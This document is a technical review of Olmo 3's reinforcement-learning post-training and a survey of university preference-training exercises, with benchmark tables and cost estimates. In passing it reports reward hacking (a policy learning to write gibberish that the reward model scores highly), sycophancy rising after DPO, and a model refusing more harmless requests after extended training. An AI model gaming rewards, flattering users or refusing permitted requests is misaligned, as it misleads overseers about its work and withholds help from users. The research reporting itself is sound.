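Dolci Think RL has 104,869 prompts, and the version for Instruct has 171,950:

| Domain | Think RL | Instruct RL | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) | 1 if the answer matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Instruction following | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) | 1 if the response meets every constraint, otherwise 0 |
| Code | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) | Based on test results |
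| General chat | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) | A score from 0 to 1 by an LLM judge |

The math verifier uses SymPy, a symbolic algebra program that can detect when two differently written expressions are equal. This makes it more flexible than Tülu 3's GSM8K verifier, which compares the last number in the response with the correct answer.

For code, the verifier runs the program on a set of test cases. The team tried rewarding the fraction of tests passed and rewarding only programs that pass every test. A program that passes nine of ten tests gets 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

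Many coding problems came without tests, so GPT-4.1 rewrote each problem, wrote a solution and then wrote tests. The team ran the solution on the tests, kept the problem if more than 80% of them passed, and deleted the tests that failed. This removes problems whose solution and tests often disagree, but if the solution and a test share a mistake, the test remains and penalizes correct programs.

Each instruction-following prompt has up to five constraints, drawn from IFEval and from the training set of IFBench, a newer benchmark of the same kind. A response must meet every constraint in the prompt to get any reward.

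A program can't verify the quality of a general chat response, so a judge model, Qwen3 32B with thinking mode off, scores it instead. Some prompts come with a reference answer for the judge to compare against, but the score is still a language model's assessment. This part of the training is closer to InstructGPT's learned rewards than to RLVR. Qwen3 32B also generated the chosen responses in the Think preference pairs, so it influences the model in two successive stages.

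The chat prompts come from Tülu 3's SFT data, a newer WildChat collection, and college-level exam questions with expert-written answers. WildChat contains a lot of role-play. In an intermediate set of 57,819 prompts, one character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times, so the team limited each character to ten appearances.

The team also removed easy prompts from the Think data. They had the starting checkpoint answer each prompt eight times and dropped any prompt it solved more than five times. For the 32B model, they reused the 7B model's filtered prompts to save time and relied on active sampling for the rest of the filtering.

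### Why generating responses dominates the cost

In a typical run, each training step took about 1,000 seconds. Updating the model took 125 seconds, and the training GPUs spent the rest waiting for responses. The 32B Think run used 160 GPUs for generation and 64 for training, and the 7B Think run used 56 and 16.

Ettinger and colleagues estimate that generation used about 14 times as much compute as training for the 7B model and 5 times as much for the 32B. For the 7B model, generation had 3.5 times as many GPUs as training, and the training GPUs were busy about a quarter of the time, which gives 14. The same calculation for the 32B model gives 10, so the published figure of 5 may be too low.

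Responses averaged 14,628 tokens, but some reached the limit of about 32,000. If the GPUs waited for the longest response in each batch before starting the next batch, they would waste up to 54% of the generation compute. Continuous batching reduces this waste by starting a new response whenever one finishes.

OlmoRL also updates the weights while responses are still in progress, instead of pausing generation after every training step. The beginning of a response can therefore come from an older version of the policy than the end. The team found no loss of accuracy and reports that generation can be up to four times as fast.

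To measure the speedups, they ran two-hour tests with eight GPUs for generation and eight for training, adding one improvement at a time:

| Software | Tokens per second | Speed relative to OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 881 | 1.0 |
| With continuous batching | 975 | 1.1 |
| With better threading as well | 1,358 | 1.5 |
| With weight updates during generation as well | 2,949 | 3.3 |

Even in the fastest version, the GPUs generating text used only about 1% of their arithmetic capacity, but 43% of their memory bandwidth. Generation is slow mainly because the GPUs must read the model's weights from memory to produce each token.

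The gains held in a full run. One pass through the 7B Think data took 14 days on 72 GPUs with the older software and 7 days on 40 GPUs with the newer software, cutting GPU-hours by a factor of 3.6. Smaller groups can run all the stages too. Zhang and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 7B base model with SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on 32 older A100 GPUs, using about as much data as Olmo 3 Instruct did.

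### Starting from SFT or DPO

To test whether DPO is worth keeping before reinforcement learning, the team trained the 7B Think model for 1,000 steps from each checkpoint:

| Stages | Average of ten benchmarks | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
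| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

All three stages together gave the best average. Reinforcement learning added 1.8 points directly after SFT and 1.4 after DPO, but the DPO model still finished ahead because it started with a higher average. These averages therefore don't support Ettinger and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning improves the model more after DPO.

The size of its lead is uncertain, because each row comes from a single evaluation run. GPQA accounts for a third of the 2.2-point difference between the last two rows. It is also the noisiest benchmark in the suite, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between repeated evaluations. Without GPQA, the lead is 1.6 points.

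The choice of prompts doesn't seem to explain the result, because the SFT model did about as well on prompts filtered for the DPO model as on prompts filtered for itself.

### Mixed and single domains

Training on only one domain can hurt performance in the others. When the team trained a 7B model on instruction following alone, its AlpacaEval score fell as its IFEval score rose. The verifier checks only whether a response meets the constraints, so it can't penalize one that is unpleasant to read. When trained on all four domains, the model reached a similar IFEval score and kept its high AlpacaEval score. The judge's scores for general chat probably helped, since they reward the qualities AlpacaEval measures.

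The mixed run had lower training rewards in each domain than the single-domain runs but did at least as well on the benchmarks. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that mixing limits reward hacking, where a model finds ways to score well without doing the task better. A simpler possible explanation for the lower rewards is that the model has had less practice in each domain, because at any given step in a mixed run it has seen fewer prompts from each. Comparing the runs after the same number of prompts per domain would help separate the two explanations.

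### Olmo 3 Think, stage by stage

The final Think models show where reinforcement learning helped most. Each cell gives the scores after SFT, DPO and RL, and the last column gives the scores after the longer run:

| Benchmark | Think 7B | Think 32B | Olmo 3.1 Think 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 | 95.6 → 95.9 → 96.1 | 96.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 → 74.6 → 71.6 | 73.5 → 76.0 → 76.8 | 80.6 |
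| AIME 2025 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 | 66.2 → 70.7 → 72.5 | 78.1 |
| OMEGA (math) | 37.8 → 40.5 → 45.0 | 43.1 → 45.2 → 50.6 | 53.4 |
| ZebraLogic | 57.9 → 60.6 → 66.5 | 70.5 → 74.5 → 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 | 75.8 → 81.9 → 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFEval | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 83.9 → 80.6 → 89.0 | 93.8 |
| IFBench | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 | 33.1 → 37.0 → 31.9 | 30.9 |
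| GPQA | 45.8 → 48.6 → 46.2 | 55.7 → 57.6 → 58.1 | 56.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 | 69.1 → 78.6 → 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 | 64.8 → 65.3 → 68.8 | 83.6 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average across the suite's 17 benchmarks by 2.8 points at 7B and 1.7 at 32B. IFEval and IFBench account for over half of the gain at 7B and about three quarters at 32B. The IFEval gain may partly reflect training on the same kinds of constraint, but the team didn't use IFBench to guide development, so the 13-point IFBench gains at both sizes are better evidence of a general improvement.

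DPO and reinforcement learning improved different skills. LiveCodeBench scores rose by at least six points during DPO at both model sizes and barely changed afterwards at 7B. Instruction following got slightly worse during DPO and much better during reinforcement learning.

At 32B, the model also lost 5 points on PopQA and 4 on AlpacaEval. Rewards for chat didn't fully preserve the conversational style that AlpacaEval measures, though they seemed to in the smaller experiment on mixing.

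### The longer run behind Olmo 3.1

Ai2 first released the 32B Think model after 750 steps, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps. The extra 21 days on 224 GPUs took about 113,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly $226,000 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Ettinger and colleagues use for their estimates.

The extension raised the average over the 17 benchmarks by another 2.9 points, more than the original 750 steps had. IFBench rose by 20.5 points and AIME 2025 by 5.6. None of the three coding scores changed by more than 0.3 points, although Ai2 reported stronger coding performance when it announced the model.

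Safety improved by nearly 15 points, one of the largest gains. The score on one set of harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals rose from 25.6 to 71.7. But the share of similarly written harmless requests that the model answered fell from 99.7% to 92.3%. The model seems to have become more cautious in general, not just better at recognizing harm.

This is surprising because safety scores mostly fell during reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. The chat data may be the cause. Some of its prompts come from Tülu 3's SFT mixture, which includes harmful requests paired with refusals. If any of those requests remained after filtering, the judge would have rewarded refusals that matched the reference. Repeating the run without these prompts would test this.

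Scores were still rising when the team ran out of compute, so a longer run might have helped. But the AlpacaEval score fell another 5 points, back to its level after SFT, and might have kept falling with more training.

### The Instruct run

Olmo 3 Instruct follows the same sequence of stages, but its SFT stage starts from the Think SFT checkpoint instead of the base model. In a test on a 7B development model, this raised the average score after Instruct SFT from 44.5 to 47.8. The answers stayed short and contained no leftover reasoning passages.

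For reinforcement learning, the team chose easier math and coding datasets, skipped the difficulty filter, and limited responses to 8,000 tokens for the 7B model and 16,000 for the 32B. The scores after SFT, DPO and RL were:

| Benchmark | Instruct 7B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 74.4 → 86.6 → 93.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 → 23.5 → 44.3 | 12.7 → 35.2 → 67.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 8.2 → 23.3 → 57.9 |
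| ZebraLogic | 18.0 → 28.4 → 32.9 | 30.6 → 51.1 → 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 35.4 → 49.6 → 54.7 |
| IFEval | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 |
| IFBench | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |
| PopQA | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 23.7 → 28.5 → 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 42.2 → 69.7 → 59.8 |
| BFCL (function calling) | 48.9 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 57.0 → 58.6 → 58.8 |
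| Safety | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 92.1 → 88.9 → 89.5 |

Instruct gained far more on competition math than the Think models, which already wrote long solutions before reinforcement learning. Instruct had more room to improve, and it may have learned to write out more of its working within the token limit. Function calling hardly changed, and none of the prompts in this stage targeted it.

The model trained on preference pairs with limited length differences started reinforcement learning with lower scores, but it improved more steadily and ended up ahead. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that concise solutions make better use of the 8,000-token limit, since a model that needs fewer tokens per step can fit more steps into its answer.

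The team chose the final checkpoint using both benchmark scores and informal tests by hand. When average scores were tied, they gave more weight to benchmarks that don't reward longer answers. In the informal tests, a 16,000-token limit caused undesirable behavior in the 7B model and an 8,000-token limit did so in the 32B, although the benchmark scores were similar either way.

### RL-Zero and the contamination check

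RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO, so it starts from a base model that hasn't been tuned for chat formatting. Plain prompts worked much better than the usual templates with special markers for reasoning. The math prompt is just an instruction to solve the problem step by step and put the answer on the last line.

The team reduced several large math collections to 13,314 problems by grouping similar questions, keeping one from each group, and removing any that the base model solved in all eight attempts. Scores on AIME rose sharply over the first couple of hundred steps, then more slowly. For Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero, the team raised the response limit from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens and began including unfinished responses in the loss. Scores rose more slowly at first but eventually leveled off higher, at around 50%.

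The chance of solving a problem in at least one of 32 attempts also rose. Ettinger and colleagues take this as evidence that training extended the model's abilities beyond those of the base model. It is some evidence against the view that RLVR only makes existing solutions more reliable, but 32 attempts may be too few to tell, because in experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models often overtook the trained ones only with many more attempts.

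Researchers can also use RL-Zero to compare midtraining data. The team trained two early base models this way, and the one with too little reasoning data never learned to write longer solutions or check its own work.

These results would mean little if the base model had already seen the test problems. This concern comes from experiments with spurious rewards, which don't depend on whether an answer is right. As *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) recounts, training with random rewards or incorrect labels greatly improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B but helped OLMo 2 and Llama 3 less, probably because Qwen's training data included benchmark problems and reinforcement learning brought out memorized answers.

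To check for this, the team trained the Olmo 3 base model on the RL-Zero prompts and gave each response a random reward of 0 or 1. Such rewards favor no response over any other on average, so they can't teach the model math. None of the benchmark scores improved, and some got worse. Ettinger and colleagues conclude that decontamination worked.

The result is reassuring but doesn't rule out contamination, because random rewards may fail to bring out memorized answers in some models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewarding incorrect answers substantially improved Qwen3-8B but not OLMo 2 7B or Llama 3.1 8B. The latter two may be uncontaminated, or they may respond differently to this kind of training. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a way to study the effect of the starting model, by finetuning Olmo 3 and other models toward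 or away from a target answer before reinforcement learning. A similar control for RL-Zero would deliberately add AIME problems to the midtraining data. If random rewards then raised the AIME score, the flat scores in the original test would be much stronger evidence that the data was clean.

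## What student preference-training exercises ask for

The extended run behind Olmo 3.1 Think took about 113,000 GPU-hours. University courses teach many of the same methods on compute budgets that range from a few minutes on a free GPU to about 50 hours on a fast one. This section describes a selection of course exercises, most of them from Stanford. It leaves out self-study material such as Hugging Face's courses and ARENA, a training program for AI safety engineers.

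### Ready-made preferences

The quickest of these exercises takes about ten minutes of training. In National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW7 RLHF* (2025), students train a model to take a side on whether it is ethical for AI to generate art in the style of Studio Ghibli. They start from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated the training data, which consists of 50 prompts, each with one supporting and one opposing answer.

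The course supplies working DPO code, and students change three settings: the share of prompts for which the supporting answer is labeled as chosen, the number of prompts, and the number of epochs. The required comparisons take four runs of two to three minutes each on a T4, an older GPU available through Google's Colab service. Two of these runs use the same prompts and answers with opposite labels, so students can easily see the labels' effect. Students then test how far the new opinion spreads by asking the model about Disney-style art and Bach-style music, and by asking in Chinese.

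The homework is worth ten points: 5.5 for questions about the InstructGPT, DPO and DeepSeek papers, 3.5 for observations of the trained models, and 1 for the output files. In one question, students calculate the reward-model loss for two responses with reward scores of 3.0 and 1.3. The answer is −log σ(1.7), or about 0.17. Students don't have to write a loss function or a training loop.

Students write more of the code in llmsystem's *Assignment 7*, from Carnegie Mellon's course on LLM systems. They build a small version of the InstructGPT method using Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two responses. First they write the ranking loss for a reward model based on DistilBERT, a small language model suited to classifying text. Then they write the reinforcement learning trainer, which uses this reward model to train GPT-2, a small model from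 2019. The course supplies the scripts for data preparation, training and evaluation. The assignment has no SFT stage, so reinforcement learning starts from the base GPT-2 model.

The reward model is worth 40 points and must pick the preferred response in at least 60% of validation pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Another 40 points are for reinforcement learning that visibly raises the average reward, such as from −0.5 to +0.5. The last 20 are for showing clearly different reward distributions before and after training. The staff warn that gibberish may receive high rewards because the policy learns to exploit flaws in the reward model. Since the trained policy is graded on the same reward model's scores, a student could meet the criteria with a model that writes nonsense. The handout gives no estimate of the compute needed.

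A robotics task makes it easier to tell whether a reward model has learned the right thing. In *Assignment #3* (2025) from Stanford CS234, a reinforcement learning course, students work with Hopper, a one-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, instead of a language model. They first train the robot with supplied PPO code and the simulator's own reward function. Then they fit a reward function to a supplied dataset of preferences between pairs of movement sequences, each of which makes an eight-second video.

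Before training on these preferences, students watch five pairs and decide whether they agree with the labels. They then implement the reward model, run PPO on its scores, and check whether the learned reward and the original reward rise together. This check isn't possible for general chat, because the true reward is unknown.

Students also implement SFT and DPO for the same robot. DPO assumes a single response to a prompt, but the robot must keep reacting to its surroundings. The students' model therefore generates a sequence of actions, of which the robot carries out only the first. The model then generates a new sequence from the resulting position.

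Learning from preferences accounts for 52 of the assignment's 94 points. The rest cover reward design, a proof about choosing among uncertain options, and the ethics of news recommendation. The first part requires six PPO runs of up to 90 minutes each, or up to nine hours in total. Assignments in the course, Stanford CS234, still include the basics of learning from human feedback, according to its *Course Description & Logistics* for winter 2026.

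### SFT and DPO from a base model

Two other Stanford courses have exercises that take a base model through both SFT and DPO. One is CS336, in which students build language models from scratch. Its optional *CS336 Assignment 5 Supplement (alignment)* (2025) starts from Llama 3.1 8B, the same base model as Tülu 3 8B.

Students first test the base model on four benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects), GSM8K, AlpacaEval and SimpleSafetyTests (harmful requests). They write code to extract answers from the responses and read ten failed responses per benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct judges the chat and safety responses and requires two GPUs with more than 80 GB of memory each.

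For SFT, the course supplies a mixture of UltraChat conversations and safety examples, each cut to one prompt and one response. Students write the data loader and training script. The loader joins the examples into one long text and cuts it into sequences of 512 tokens, without marking which tokens belong to a prompt. The loss therefore covers prompts as well as responses, unlike in Tülu 3. The staff estimate that one epoch takes 24 hours on an H100 GPU. Students then repeat all four evaluations and try to get the model to help with three malicious tasks.

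The DPO stage uses single-turn conversations from HH-RLHF. Students write the standard loss and train for one epoch, with a suggested β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. They keep the policy on one GPU and the reference model on another, rather than storing the reference log-probabilities in advance as the Tülu 3 team did. Afterwards they run the four benchmarks again to see whether DPO has reduced the model's knowledge or math ability.

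Students save the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, but the suggested measure of accuracy doesn't match the DPO loss. It counts a pair as correct if the chosen response has a higher log-probability than the rejected one, and ignores the reference model. Suppose training raises the log-probability of a long chosen response from −220 to −210 and lowers that of a short rejected one from −100 to −110. With β = 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.1 · (10 + 10) = 2, so the model has learned the preference, but the pair still counts as wrong because −210 is lower than −110. This measure favors short responses and could lead students to save a worse checkpoint.

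Evaluating the base and SFT models is worth 32 of the supplement's 61 points, while the preference stage is worth only 8. The effect of DPO on safety is hard to predict. DPO on HH-Harmless made Olmo 3 7B less safe, but a student's model, which has had much less safety training, might still become safer.

The other course is Stanford's CS224R, on deep reinforcement learning. Its default final project, *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, uses Qwen 2.5 0.5B Base, a model one sixteenth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. Students work alone or in teams of up to three on two tasks, instruction following and arithmetic puzzles.

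For instruction following, students write the SFT code and train on SmolTalk, a collection of responses by GPT-4o. They then apply DPO to UltraFeedback pairs. They also train a reward model on those pairs and use it for reinforcement learning with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out). Like GRPO, RLOO compares several responses to the same prompt, but from each response's reward it subtracts the average reward of the other responses instead of the whole group's. If two of eight responses are correct, with a reward of 1 each, a correct response has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, compared with 0.75 in OlmoRL.

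UltraFeedback's responses may have been too weak to help Tülu 3 70B much, but most are probably better than what a 0.5B model could write.

Students evaluate their model by having a 70B reward model from Nvidia score its responses and those of Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. The course expects the student's model to score higher on at least 60% of the prompts. *Default Project*, a project report by Hellman, compares SFT and DPO on this task.

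The implementation is the first half of the project. Each team then adds its own extension, such as synthetic data or tool use, and can earn extra credit on a leaderboard with hidden test prompts. The project counts for half the course grade, divided among a proposal, a milestone report, a poster and a final report. Each student gets $100 in cloud credits for the homework and the project, which the staff estimate is enough for more than 200 GPU-hours.

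### Exercises with verifiable rewards

The second task in the CS224R project, Countdown, has a verifiable reward. The model gets a few numbers and has to combine them to reach a target. Given 3, 7 and 25 and a target of 46, it could answer 25 + 3 × 7. A supplied function gives some credit for an answer in a readable format and more for a correct one. Students begin with SFT on supplied solutions that demonstrate checking and backtracking, then use the reward function in both DPO and RLOO.

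For DPO, they build their own on-policy preference pairs:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the SFT model.
2. Score both with the reward function.
3. Mark the higher-scoring response as chosen and the other as rejected, and drop the pair if they tie.

If the SFT model has a 30% chance of solving each puzzle and always uses the right format, exactly one of the two responses is correct in 42% of cases (2 · 0.3 · 0.7), and the other 58% are ties. In practice, some puzzles are easier than others, which makes ties more common. The course expects a final Countdown score of at least 0.3 and expects both DPO and RLOO to beat the SFT model.

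Students may no longer have to build these pairs. A participant in the spring 2026 course published two models trained for Countdown. The first used IPO, a variant of DPO whose loss aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. *cs224r-default-project-ipo* (ba144220, 2026) lists a ready-made set of Countdown pairs as its training data. The second used RLOO, and *cs224r-default-project-rloo* (ba144220, 2026) reports a reward of 1.0 for a correct equation.

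The required part of Stanford's *CS336 Assignment 5 (alignment)* (2025) has no preference data. Students train Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B Base on competition problems from MATH. The models they built in earlier assignments are too weak for this. The course supplies the problems, reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, the verifier and a set of unit tests. Students write the losses and training loops themselves and may not use Hugging Face's ready-made trainer.

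They try three ways of improving the model:

- **SFT.** They train on 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and then all of the R1 examples, and again on only those that reach the correct answer. The target is 15% accuracy on the validation problems.
- **Expert iteration.** The model writes several solutions to each problem, the verifier removes the wrong ones, and SFT on the rest produces the next version of the model. Students repeat this five times, again aiming for 15%.
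- **GRPO.** With the suggested settings, the model writes 256 responses per step, in groups of eight, for 200 steps. The target is 25%.

Each method starts from the base model. The staff keep SFT and reinforcement learning separate because they consider these models too small to show a benefit from combining the two. The GRPO part therefore resembles Olmo 3 RL-Zero more than the usual sequence of stages. It also omits the KL penalty, which made no difference in the staff's experiments.

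Much of the work consists of controlled comparisons, in which students run GRPO with and without subtracting the group average, dividing by the standard deviation, averaging the loss within each response, and clipping. Such tests required too much compute for most of OlmoRL's changes, but with a 1.5B-parameter model, most take about two H100-hours each. Small differences in accuracy may still be noise. The staff recommend evaluating on at least 1,024 problems, and with 1,024, an accuracy of 25% has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

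The main prompt has the model put its reasoning and its answer inside separate tags. GRPO with this prompt quickly raises accuracy, but much of the apparent gain may come from learning an unfamiliar format. The staff cite earlier research in which the base model, given just the question, was already as accurate as it was after more than 100 steps of training with the tagged prompt. The research suggests that the model had seen similar questions and answers in pretraining.

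The estimated times total 52 H100-hours, or roughly $100 to $170 at the hourly prices Stanford CS336 listed for self-study in June 2025. A leaderboard accounts for 16 of the 66 points, and students compete on it for the highest accuracy they can reach in four hours on two H100s, without extra data or other models.

NYU's *Building LLM Reasoners Assignment 3* (2026) is a modified version of the Stanford assignment that goes from a baseline test to SFT and then GRPO. The spring 2026 page for Stanford's CS336 still lists the reasoning work as required and DPO as optional.

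A project in Ohio State University's CSE 5525 (2026) comes closer to the Tülu 3 recipe. Students train a model of about 1B parameters through Tinker, a hosted training service, starting with SFT and continuing with either preference training or reinforcement learning. They then use Ai2's evaluation software to test the model on IFEval, GSM8K, short Python problems and Tülu 3's safety tests. Students may not train on evaluation prompts.

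### The exercises by stage

In the table, "students" means students write the code or make the data for a stage. "Supplied" means the course or the starting model provides it, even if students run the code or change its settings.

| Exercise | Prompt selection | SFT | Making preference data | DPO or reward model | RLVR | Multi-skill evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, homework 7 | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Absent | Absent |
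| llmsystem, assignment 7 | Supplied | Absent | Supplied | Students | Absent | Absent |
| Stanford CS234, assignment 3 | Absent | Students | Supplied | Students | Absent | Absent |
| Stanford CS336, optional supplement | Supplied | Students | Supplied | Students | Absent | Students |
| Stanford CS224R, instruction following | Supplied | Students | Supplied | Students | Absent | Absent |
| Stanford CS224R, Countdown | Supplied | Students | Students | Students | Students | Absent |
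| Stanford CS336, required part | Supplied | Students | Absent | Absent | Students | Absent |

The two RLVR exercises provide the verifiers, and students write the reinforcement learning code around them. CS234 also uses a programmed reward, but it measures a robot's movement rather than checking a response. Each of the two CS224R tasks has its own training data and tests, so neither evaluates a model across several skills.

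## Which stages and choices the exercises omit or merge

A course exercise usually has to teach one algorithm in limited time, on hardware that every student can get. Following the Tülu 3 recipe takes far more. Lambert and colleagues report the number of GPUs and the duration of each final run, which gives these totals in H100-hours:

| Stage | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 32 × 6 = 192 | 64 × 50 = 3,200 |
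| DPO | 8 × 10 = 80 | 64 × 19 = 1,216 |
| Reward model | 8 × 9 = 72 | Reused from 8B |
| RLVR | 8 × 65 = 520 | 48 × 60 = 2,880 |
| Total | 864 | 7,296 |

At $2 per GPU-hour, the 8B runs cost about $1,700, excluding writing and judging the preference data, evaluation, and the trial runs that led to the final settings. The required part of Stanford CS336's alignment assignment takes about 52 hours.

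Besides lowering costs, simplifying the recipes makes exercises easier to grade. When all students use the same data and settings, staff can compare their results and set a pass mark. Staff can also check a DPO loss with a unit test, which they can't do for the quality of a data mixture. Small exercises can also isolate effects that are hard to see in a full recipe. Students at National Taiwan University swap the labels and see the model's stated opinion change, and CS336 students test parts of GRPO one at a time.

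The totals also suggest DPO is a sensible stage to teach first. It raised Tülu 3 8B's average score by 4.1 points using 80 GPU-hours, while RLVR added 0.4 points using 520. The comparison is a little unfair to RLVR because the released checkpoint comes from before the end of the run.

### Prompts and supervised finetuning

Most exercises supply the prompts, so students don't decide which skills to train. They also can't see how easily test questions get into training data.

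The Tülu 3 team checked whether training prompts overlapped with test questions. A token in a test question counts as matched if it belongs to a run of eight tokens that also appears in the training prompt. If one training prompt matches more than half of a test question's tokens, the two overlap. For example, if a 40-token question shares one run of 12 tokens and another of 10 with a training prompt, 22 of its tokens match, or 55%, so the two overlap. This rule also catches math problems that differ only in their numbers. The team also tried comparing embeddings, which represent meaning as vectors, but found it hard to tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar topic.

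A dataset counted as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of the questions in any benchmark. The team dropped every dataset that overlapped this much with an unseen benchmark. For development benchmarks, they dropped the dataset if this didn't hurt performance much, and otherwise removed only the matching examples. NuminaMath lost 11.3% of its examples because of overlap with MATH. Ohio State's CSE 5525 forbids training on evaluation prompts, but students could break that rule by accident if a public dataset contains copies of those prompts.

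Some exercises skip SFT. The Taiwanese homework starts from a model already trained with SFT, and Carnegie Mellon's llmsystem assignment goes straight from a base model to reinforcement learning. Students therefore can't see what SFT contributes or how much its data matters. In Tülu 3, replacing the old SFT mixture with the new one raised the 8B model's average score by 11.8 points, nearly three times the gain from DPO.

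Students who do train an SFT model usually get a finished data mixture. In the optional Stanford CS336 supplement, they read ten random examples and comment on their quality. This is useful, but it doesn't show them what happens when a kind of data is missing. The required assignment goes further, since students vary the number of examples and filter out wrong solutions, but only for math.

### Preference data and DPO settings

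For DPO, students usually download preference datasets such as HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. The responses come from other models, so students can't see how their own model's mistakes enter the data, or how often a judge prefers a response that ignores part of the prompt. In CS224R's Countdown task, however, students sample and score their own pairs.

Downloaded pairs can also give a model unintended traits. In their slides on Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert list models that identify themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. They also describe a model that scored better on hallucination benchmarks but seemed to hallucinate more in informal use, which they trace to length bias in the data. A student would need to read both the pairs and the trained model's answers to notice either problem.

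Replacing UltraFeedback with Ai2's own mixes was worth 1.8 points for Tülu 3 8B and 3.3 for the 70B model. The choice of dataset matters at 1B too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) applied DPO to the OLMo 2 1B SFT model with several public datasets. These are its scores on three of the benchmarks, where ARC-Challenge contains school science questions and HellaSwag tests commonsense sentence completion:

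| Preference data | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 38.1 | 48.5 | 40.6 |
| HelpSteer | 38.7 | 49.3 | 40.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 41.8 | 49.8 | 41.2 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | 43.6 | 52.4 | 41.8 |

A student who tried only HelpSteer might conclude that DPO does almost nothing for these skills. The datasets differ in both size and quality, so the table doesn't show which matters more.

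Exercises also tend to recommend a single DPO setting, as the CS336 supplement does. If the result is poor, students can't tell whether the data, the loss or the setting caused it. In Tülu 3, length-normalized DPO on the same data produced average scores from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of epochs.

### Reinforcement learning after DPO

In the recipes, reinforcement learning starts from the DPO checkpoint, but courses more often teach DPO and reinforcement learning as alternatives. CS224R students compare DPO and RLOO as ways of improving an SFT model, and CSE 5525 students choose either preference training or reinforcement learning. The required CS336 assignment contains no preference training.

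These students can't observe how one stage changes what the next one can do. In the test on Olmo 3 Think 7B, reinforcement learning after DPO ended 2.2 points above reinforcement learning directly after SFT. The students also can't see a later stage reverse an earlier drop in a score or make it worse. In one case, the IFEval score fell during DPO and then rose well above its original level. In most of the Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, safety scores that had already dropped fell further in a later stage.

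Keeping the methods separate makes sense when the aim is to compare them, because students can then attribute any improvement to one algorithm. CS224R students could add the missing comparison with little extra work by starting another RLOO run from their DPO checkpoint.

### Evaluation, seeds and checkpoints

CS224R grades the instruction-following model mainly on how often a reward model scores its responses above another model's, and llmsystem grades the rise in average reward. Neither measure can show whether the model got worse at another skill. The CS336 supplement and CSE 5525 do test several skills, including safety.

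Even a safety score can hide what changed. The six tests behind Tülu 3's safety average gave these results for the 8B model:

| Safety test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (direct harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| WildGuardTest (direct and disguised requests) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
| JailbreakTrigger (13 jailbreak methods) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| WildJailbreakTest (disguised requests, some harmless) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
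| Do-Anything-Now (jailbreak templates) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| XSTest (harmful requests and harmless lookalikes) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |

Do-Anything-Now accounts for more than half of the drop in the safety average, while XSTest improved. The CS336 supplement tests safety with direct requests. The closest equivalent to that test is HarmBench, where Tülu 3 8B lost less than four points. A student who tests only with direct requests could easily miss most of the drop.

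Sycophancy is another side effect that a win rate can miss, and a judge that favors agreeable answers might even count an increase in it as an improvement. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubles after DPO and stays high after RLVR. DPO on only the GPT-judged pairs produced less of it than DPO on only the delta-learning pairs.

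The scoring program can mislead students too. Lambert and colleagues found that looking for a MATH answer in three formats instead of one could raise a model's score by up to 10 points. If the program accepts only one format, a model that has only learned that format seems to have learned math.

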